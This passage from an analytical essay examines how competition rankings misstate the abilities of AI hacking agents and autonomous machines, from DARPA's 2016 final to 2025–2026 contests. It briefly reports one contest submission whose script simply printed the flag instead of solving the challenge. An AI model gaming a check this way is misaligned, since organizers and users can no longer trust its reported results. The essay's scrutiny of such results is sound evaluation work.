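
The averages also combine strong agents with weak ones. People did better on average in reverse engineering, but the best agent solved two of the three challenges in that category, while no agent running on the small Haiku 3.5 model solved any. A team dividing its work should consider the particular agent it has, whose weak points may be quite different from the average agent's.

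### Agents among the top teams in Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark

Mixed teams were common near the top of Hack The Box's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, held from May 15 to 20, 2026. The event was mainly a puzzle competition, open to company teams of up to 30 people. According to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, 54 teams registered accounts for AI agents, including 17 of the top 25 and 16 of the next 75. The other 21 ranked below the top 100.

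Hack The Box itself points out that these figures don't show that agents caused the high rankings. If the same 25 expert teams would fill the top 25 places with or without AI, and 17 of them added agents that solved nothing, 17 of the top 25 teams would still have agents. The real agents did solve some challenges, but strong teams adopted them most, so some of the pattern would have appeared anyway. Companies that can spare more staff may also find it easier to pay for agents.

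Agent accounts submitted flags worth 4.6% of all the points awarded, but only 46 of the 93 accounts were active. That share also doesn't reliably separate the work of AI from the work of people, because a player could have solved a challenge with AI and submitted the flag from a personal account, or directed an agent closely and let it submit.

Help Net Security headlined its article on the benchmark with a result from a different contest, the best human team's win over the best AI team at Neurogrid in November 2025. The human team solved all 36 challenges, and the AI team solved 32. Hack The Box later compared 120 AI teams with 958 human teams on the same challenges.

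Hack The Box says the AI teams often worked with people in the loop, so many of them were mixed. Across all active teams, AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human teams, but among the top 5% the ratio fell to 1.69. Hack The Box takes this to mean that AI helps experts less. That could be true, but the ratio would also fall if the people on AI teams were more skilled on average than those on human teams, because comparing only the best teams removes part of that difference.

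Hack The Box sells cybersecurity training to companies, so it benefits from the conclusion that AI makes people faster but they still need expertise. Its data are compatible with this conclusion but don't test it against alternatives.

### Comparisons that could divide the credit

Four kinds of evidence would help to separate what people and systems contribute, and most of them exist in some form:

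| Evidence | What it could show | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| The same system with and without people | What the people add | The 2017 test with 85 programs, and the 2026 agent's second try with hints |
| The same team with and without its system | What the system adds | Apparently no controlled test in a live competition |
| The system alone on the same challenges | Whether it needs the team at all | The 12 agent combinations in the 2026 study, but nothing for Mechanical Phish at DEF CON |
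| Logs of who did what | How the work was divided | The student chats from the 2026 study, and the submissions to CSAW's 2025 contest |

CSAW, a student-run cybersecurity event, required the most complete logs. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 16 challenges in which teams had to submit their conversations with the AI or a full record of what their agents did. Teams got no points for a correct flag unless their submission showed how they had found it. The organizers rejected one submission because its script just printed the flag, and another because a person had told a supposedly autonomous agent which flaws to exploit.

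The 17 teams in which people directed the AI solved an average of 2.7 challenges. Two teams with autonomous agents averaged 5.5, and three teams that combined both approaches averaged 7.7. Xi and colleagues warn against concluding that more autonomy caused the better results, because teams able to build agents probably already had more experience. The groups were also small, and one of the 17 human-directed teams solved 8 challenges, more than either autonomous team.

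The logs also show that the AI often led the problem-solving in teams described as "human-directed". The researchers used a language model to classify 48 conversations from these teams, and it labeled 29 as led by the AI. Two people who checked 15 of the classifications agreed with 12. Without the logs, the organizers would have credited the students with a lot of work the AI did.

Nobody can tell from a log what would have happened without the agent. If the agent finds a flaw at noon, a player might have found it by one o'clock anyway.

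The evidence lacks a comparison of the same teams with and without their agents. A team can't retry a challenge fairly once it knows the answer, so organizers would have to divide the challenges. They could give 40 teams 16 new challenges and let each team use its agent on a randomly chosen half. On each challenge, some teams would have an agent and others would not. Strong teams would count equally in both groups, which would remove the main problem with the Hack The Box figures.

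Such a test would still slightly understate the benefit of agents, because a team could use the time its agent saved to work on the other eight challenges. It would also need close supervision, as the mass disqualifications at RITSEC suggest. An attack-defense final would be harder to divide, since a flaw the agent found in one program might help the players with another. The leading teams in the 2026 DEF CON final probably used agents, but they don't seem to have published logs or run this kind of comparison, so we can't tell how much the players and the AI each contributed to their places.

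## What a finishing place measures and what it hides

A team's finishing place is one more than the number of teams that scored higher. It compares the team with one set of opponents, under one set of rules, on one occasion. How much it shows about a machine depends on the teams' scores and on how the machine got into the competition.

### Uneven gaps between places

PPP won the 2016 DEF CON final by 14,664 points, according to Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016). That lead was larger than the 12,365-point gap between sixth place and last, a range that included ten of the 15 entrants. Only 47 points separated seventh place from eighth.

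| To draw level with | Mayhem needed | As a share of its own score |
|---|---|---|
| 14th | 1,321 points | 1.8% |
| 10th | 5,997 | 8.3% |
| 7th | 8,812 | 12.2% |
| 2nd | 26,844 | 37.3% |
| 1st | 41,508 | 57.6% |

With about 12% more points, Mayhem would have risen eight places. It might have needed fewer, because a successful attack also took points from the victim. Last place therefore makes Mayhem look further behind the middle of the field than it was, although the middle was a long way behind PPP.

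Totals can mislead too, because they depend on how the organizers weight each part of the game. In the 2018 final, HITCON came third with 726 points and A0E came fourth with 712, according to Order of the Overflow. A0E did better on attack (275 points to 215) and on defense (400 to 328). HITCON finished ahead because it earned 184 points, to A0E's 37, on separate problems where all teams competed for the best solution. On attack and defense alone, A0E would have been third and HITCON fifth.

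### What a machine would have scored by doing nothing

fuzyll estimated that five of the seven machines in DARPA's 2016 final scored less than they would have by doing nothing. An idle machine leaves the original programs in place and never attacks. Under DARPA's formula, it earns 200 points a round for each program, or 100 if somebody exploits it. The estimate assumes that an attack that worked on any machine in a round would also have worked on the idle one.

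In round 9, for example, 15 programs were in play and attacks succeeded on five of them. The idle machine would have earned 10 × 200 + 5 × 100 = 2,500 points. Mayhem earned 3,099 that round, and Galactica earned 1,994.

Over the whole game, attacks succeeded in 259 of the 1,422 cases of a program being in play for a round:

**1,422 × 200 − 259 × 100 = 258,500**

| Place | System | Score | Compared with doing nothing |
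|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mayhem | 270,042 | +11,542 |
| 2 | Xandra | 262,036 | +3,536 |
| | *Doing nothing* | *258,500* | |
| 3 | Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | −4,048 |
| 4 | Rubeus | 251,759 | −6,741 |
| 5 | Galactica | 247,534 | −10,966 |
| 6 | Jima | 246,437 | −12,063 |
| 7 | Crspy | 236,248 | −22,252 |

Mayhem scored 47% of the theoretical maximum, but an entrant that did nothing would have scored 45%, enough for third place and $750,000. Mayhem earned 3.7% of the 310,300 points between an idle machine and a perfect one.

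Fuzyll's analysis accepts the organizers' score for each round without checking it. It may also miss attacks that failed only because every rival had already patched the program. Those attacks would have worked on an idle machine, so the true baseline could be lower. Somebody would have to rerun all the submitted attacks on the original programs to find out.

A small number of missed attacks would change the idle machine's place. It would lose 100 points for each additional program open to attack in a given round, and 41 such cases would put it behind Mechanical Phish. At about 13 rounds for each exploited program, roughly three more programs would be enough. It would fall to last place with 223 cases.

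Team Shellphish doubt that rivals held back many attacks, because Mayhem patched only ten programs and so was usually still a target. Their own estimate assumes that once a program was first exploited, an idle machine kept losing points on it in every later round. By that estimate, an idle machine would have scored 255,678 points, which is also third place.

The figure of 258,500 also assumes that untouched programs would have passed every availability test, but first-round averages ranged from 98.2% for Mechanical Phish to 99.9% for Jima. If the idle machine had matched Mechanical Phish's average throughout, it would have scored about 253,950 and come fourth. As a rough check, the stalled Mayhem scored 159,715 points from round 38 onward, and an idle machine would have scored 160,100 over the same rounds by this calculation. The estimate is therefore probably close, and an idle machine would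 almost certainly have finished well above the bottom.

fuzyll still considers the game well designed. In DARPA's qualifying round, the organizers ran their own attacks on every program, and a machine that returned the originals scored zero. In the final, a machine lost security points only when a rival's attack succeeded. fuzyll argues that this suited DARPA's purpose, since general hardening already existed and DARPA wanted machines that could both prove a flaw and fix it. The high idle score would then reflect how hard the problem was and how incomplete the machines were, and it should fall as machines improve. The formula supports that prediction: if rivals had been able to exploit every program in every round, an idle machine would have scored only 142,200.

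Price and colleagues, who designed the scoring, dropped their own attacks from the final because they expected most to stop working once teams had patched. They later wrote that keeping the attacks might have given teams more reason to defend. They also advised other designers to consider how a team that does nothing would fare under the rules.

The game's ranking is easy to misread, even if the game was well designed. Mechanical Phish finished third, but the ranking doesn't show that it would probably have scored more by staying idle.

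### Whether an idle team would have beaten Mayhem at DEF CON

Nobody seems to have published a similar baseline for Mayhem's match against people, though one could change how we interpret Mayhem's last place. If an idle team would have scored 60,000 points, Mayhem earned some of its 72,047 through useful work. If an idle team would have scored 75,000, Mayhem and the two human teams just above it all scored less than they would have by doing nothing.

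The result from the machine-only final doesn't apply to DEF CON. An idle team there would have avoided the round of downtime that came with each patch, but it would have stayed vulnerable to every attack on the original programs. When the organizers reran the game, those attacks repeated round after round. With fourteen strong human teams working on eight programs for three days, an idle team would probably have finished last. Somebody could check this guess against the game data from Legitimate Business Syndicate.

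### Out of how many teams?

In a puzzle competition, many registered teams usually solve nothing and score zero, which makes every other team's percentile look better.

| Entry in 2025 | Place | Among all registered teams | Among teams that solved anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, PicoCTF | 297th | Top 2.8% of 10,460 | Top 4.5% of 6,533 |
| CAI, AI vs. Humans | 20th | Top 5.0% of 403 | Top 12.7% of 158 |
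| CAI, Cyber Apocalypse | 859th | Top 10.6% of 8,129 | Top 21.5% of 3,994 |
| Palisade's Claude Code, Cyber Apocalypse | 2,496th | Top 30.7% of 8,129 | Top 62.5% of 3,994 |

A high percentile doesn't necessarily mean that a team solved many challenges. Palisade's Claude Code, in the last row, finished in the top third of all registered teams by solving 5 of 62.

The smaller field isn't always the right comparison either, because it leaves out teams that tried hard and failed. Claude scored zero at PlaidCTF, as did about 70% of the teams. Anthropic reported the zero plainly, though it could truthfully have said that only about 30% of teams did better. Its summary that Claude was "often placing in the top 25% of competitors" is more generous, since by its own figures Claude did so in three of seven contests.

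The strength of the field matters as much as its size. Ninth place among the DEF CON finalists is a much better result than 297th among mostly high-school teams, even though its percentile would be far worse.

### Starting late and stopping early

Speed breaks ties in most puzzle competitions, so an entrant's start time can affect its place. Claude started AI vs. Humans 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculated that with an on-time start, Claude would have come 22nd of 161 instead of 30th, and first of the eight AI teams instead of fourth.

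The claim about the AI teams is hard to reconcile with Petrov and Volkov's published ranking, which lists two other agents in 20th and 21st place. An entrant in 22nd would have been third among the agents. Anthropic may have used a different version of the leaderboard, since the two accounts also give different numbers of AI entries.

Agents often solve the challenges they can early on and then stall, so their place also depends on when the standings are checked. Claude stalled this way at Airbnb's event and fell from 4th to 39th.

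CAI's places depend even more on when they are recorded, because its makers stopped it after three hours in both of its spring 2025 contests (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025, *CAI*). It then fell from 6th to 20th or 21st in AI vs. Humans, and by 837 places at Cyber Apocalypse.

Neither CAI's early place nor its final place gives a quite fair comparison with the human teams. In the final ranking, CAI's three hours of work are compared with several days of theirs. The early ranking was taken when CAI was working at full speed, but the human teams knew they had days and may not have started yet. Comparing them after equal working time would be better, but organizers rarely know how long each human team worked.

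An agent's average pace can also be a poor guide to how it would have done with more time. CAI entered the UWSP Pointer Overflow contest on day 51 of 64 and solved 58 challenges in 60 hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues estimate that it would have reached the maximum of 16,000 points in about 80 hours. To do that, CAI would have had to keep up its average pace on the 27% of challenges it hadn't solved. But it solved 44 challenges in its first 8.5 hours and only 14 in the rest of the 60, when it was running part of the time, and it had presumably solved the easier ones first.

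### Ceilings and lucky runs

When a contest is too easy for the best entrants, the ranking near the top stops measuring what they can solve. In AI vs. Humans, four agents each solved 19 challenges but finished from 20th to 33rd place based on speed alone. The next agent solved 18 and came 34th.

Near the bottom of the rankings, solving one more challenge can move a team up far more places. At Cyber Apocalypse, Palisade's best agent solved two more challenges than its second-best and finished 457 places ahead of it.

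Luck affects an agent's finishing place because a language model can solve a challenge on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suppose an agent has an even chance of solving each of ten challenges. It will solve five on average, but exactly five in only about a quarter of its runs. In about one run in nine, it will solve fewer than three or more than seven. A competition records only one run, so the agent may finish hundreds of places above or below its typical result.

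Other kinds of luck affected Mayhem's generation of machines. Measurement errors in DARPA's final could have changed the order of most of the machines below first place. One machine often had no working attack, so it guessed at the secret data, and Price and colleagues found that one of its guesses was right.

Human teams also have good and bad days, but a team that has played for years has dozens of results that show how good it usually is. A new agent may have one or two, and its makers will probably have changed it before the next contest.

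### Conditions and the choice of results

Some differences between entrants can't be corrected by adjusting the results mathematically. At Airbnb's event, human teams could have at most five members, while a company can run as many copies of an agent as it can pay for. In the collegiate competitions, no one can say how many places Claude gained from its missing equipment and milder attacks, or lost because of its outdated tool.

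Makers also choose which contests to enter and which results to advertise. Palisade invited nine offensive AI startups to compete in AI vs. Humans, and none accepted. Petrov and Volkov suspect that the startups either did not need public proof or already had it. CAI's makers entered without an invitation. The agents in that ranking were therefore self-selected, and may not have included the best agents of March 2025.

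Reporting only good results can make an entrant look stronger than it is. If an average entrant plays five contests and is equally likely to finish anywhere in the field each time, its best result will on average beat 83% of the field.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues publish CAI's final places but emphasize its peak places. They advertise a mean percentile of 99.04 across the five contests, while the final places in their table give about 94. One of those contests had only AI teams. They also give 97.8 as CAI's lowest peak percentile, but sixth of 163 teams is about the 96th percentile. CAI did well even without these exaggerations.

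### What competitions offer that other tests don't

There are still good reasons to enter machines in competitions. Anthropic points out that the challenges are new, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. Its researchers also have no time to retrain a model during a contest, though they can try different prompts. A finishing place therefore gives a reasonably fair picture of what the model and its handlers could do at the time of the contest.

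In competitions, many people also attempt the same tasks under pressure, which laboratory tests often lack. A model's score of 60% on a private test is hard to interpret, but if 500 human teams tried the same challenges, the organizers know which ones people found easy and how long they took.

Outsiders can also get more out of a model than its evaluators do. In a Meta test cited by Petrov and Volkov, models succeeded at 5% of buffer overflow tasks. Researchers at Google later raised the rate to 100% with straightforward changes to the agent. Palisade also underestimated agents' abilities when it set the difficulty of AI vs. Humans, and a contest with a $7,500 prize fund was enough to show this.

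Live opponents use tricks that a test's author might never think of. In DARPA's final, one team's attacks captured the secret data and then put the victim's computer into an endless loop, which could slow down all the victim's other programs. Price and colleagues didn't measure how many points the victims lost this way, but they had tried to prevent teams from overloading one another.

The case for collegiate defense competitions is especially strong because an agent has to keep working for hours while people look for its weaknesses. Observers learned much more from Claude's trouble with the animated aquarium than from its sixth-place finish, and that trouble would probably never have appeared in a set of separate puzzles.

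These advantages come from taking part in the contest and don't depend on the ranking, so organizers who keep only the ranking lose most of them.

### What to publish beside the rank

Results for each task are the most useful addition to a finishing place. They show whether two agents with the same total solved the same challenges, and let readers apply other scoring rules. Order of the Overflow (2019) released every recorded attack and score from that year's DEF CON final, along with a database of about 1.7 gigabytes. It later stopped hosting some of the files because heavy downloading had made storage too expensive, so organizers should also arrange for somebody to keep the data. *scoring playground* is a small program that includes all the successful flag submissions from the DEF CON qualifiers of 2019 to 2021. Teams that just missed the final can use it to see which rule change would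 have let them in.

Incomplete data can leave a ranking impossible to check. roptimus (2014), in *A BS Analysis Based on Legit Data*, tried to verify the results of the 2013 DEF CON final, in which teams exchanged stolen tokens for a share of the victim's flags. Of 18,880 exchanges, 6,089 earned no flags, probably because the victim had too few left. Teams also lost flags when their services failed an availability check, but the database didn't record where those flags went. roptimus could confirm PPP's win but, without that record, couldn't reconstruct how the teams below it had reached their scores.

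Organizers of attack-defense competitions could enter an actual idle team, which would need no players, and compare the other teams' scores with its score to see which teams had gained by playing. If DARPA had done this, it could have seen without recalculating scores that most of its finalists had not gained by playing.

Organizers should also publish how long people took on each task and how many solved it. Hack The Box already measures median times, but such figures are most useful when organizers break them down by type of task, because an overall figure can hide large differences. CAI's makers report that in their own tests it was 11 times as fast as people overall, but 938 times as fast in forensics and about half as fast in cryptography.

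Repeated runs would show how much of a result was luck. After a puzzle competition, the organizers could keep the challenges running for a day and let each agent try them ten more times before anyone publishes solutions. This wouldn't work against live opponents, who learn from the first match. How much a reported success means also depends on the number of attempts. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues complain that Anthropic allowed up to 30 attempts on some challenges when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent that succeeds one time in ten has a 96% chance of at least one success in 30 attempts.

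The same researchers rightly criticize AI companies for leaving out costs, but their own figure of $119 per billion tokens is incomplete. They count alias1 as free because subscribers get unlimited use of it. A fair account would include the model fees or the cost of the computers, the number of copies running, and the hours people spent preparing the system.

The event log from DARPA (2016) is a good model for recording human interventions. The referees noted the time to the second, the round, the name of the person responsible and what that person did, so readers can follow the whole investigation of Mayhem's stall. A similar log for Claude's entry in the 2026 national collegiate final would show what "with little help" meant.

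Organizers should also list any exemptions. If a machine didn't have to defend some of the equipment, they could publish a second ranking that leaves out the points for that equipment. This would still understate the advantage the machine gained from the exemption, because the students spent time on those devices that they could have used elsewhere.

For Claude's entry in AI vs. Humans, a fuller result might look like this:

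| | |
|---|---|
| Place | 30th of 161 |
| Tasks solved | 19 of 20. About 14% of the human teams solved the one it missed |
| Human time per task | Hack The Box measures this for its challenges |
| Working time | Started 32 minutes late in a 48-hour contest |
| Runs | One, with several copies of Claude working at once |
| Cost | Missing from Anthropic's account |
| Interventions | A researcher started the script and left it alone |
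| Exemptions | None reported. All the challenges were cryptography or reverse engineering, and none required contact with another machine |
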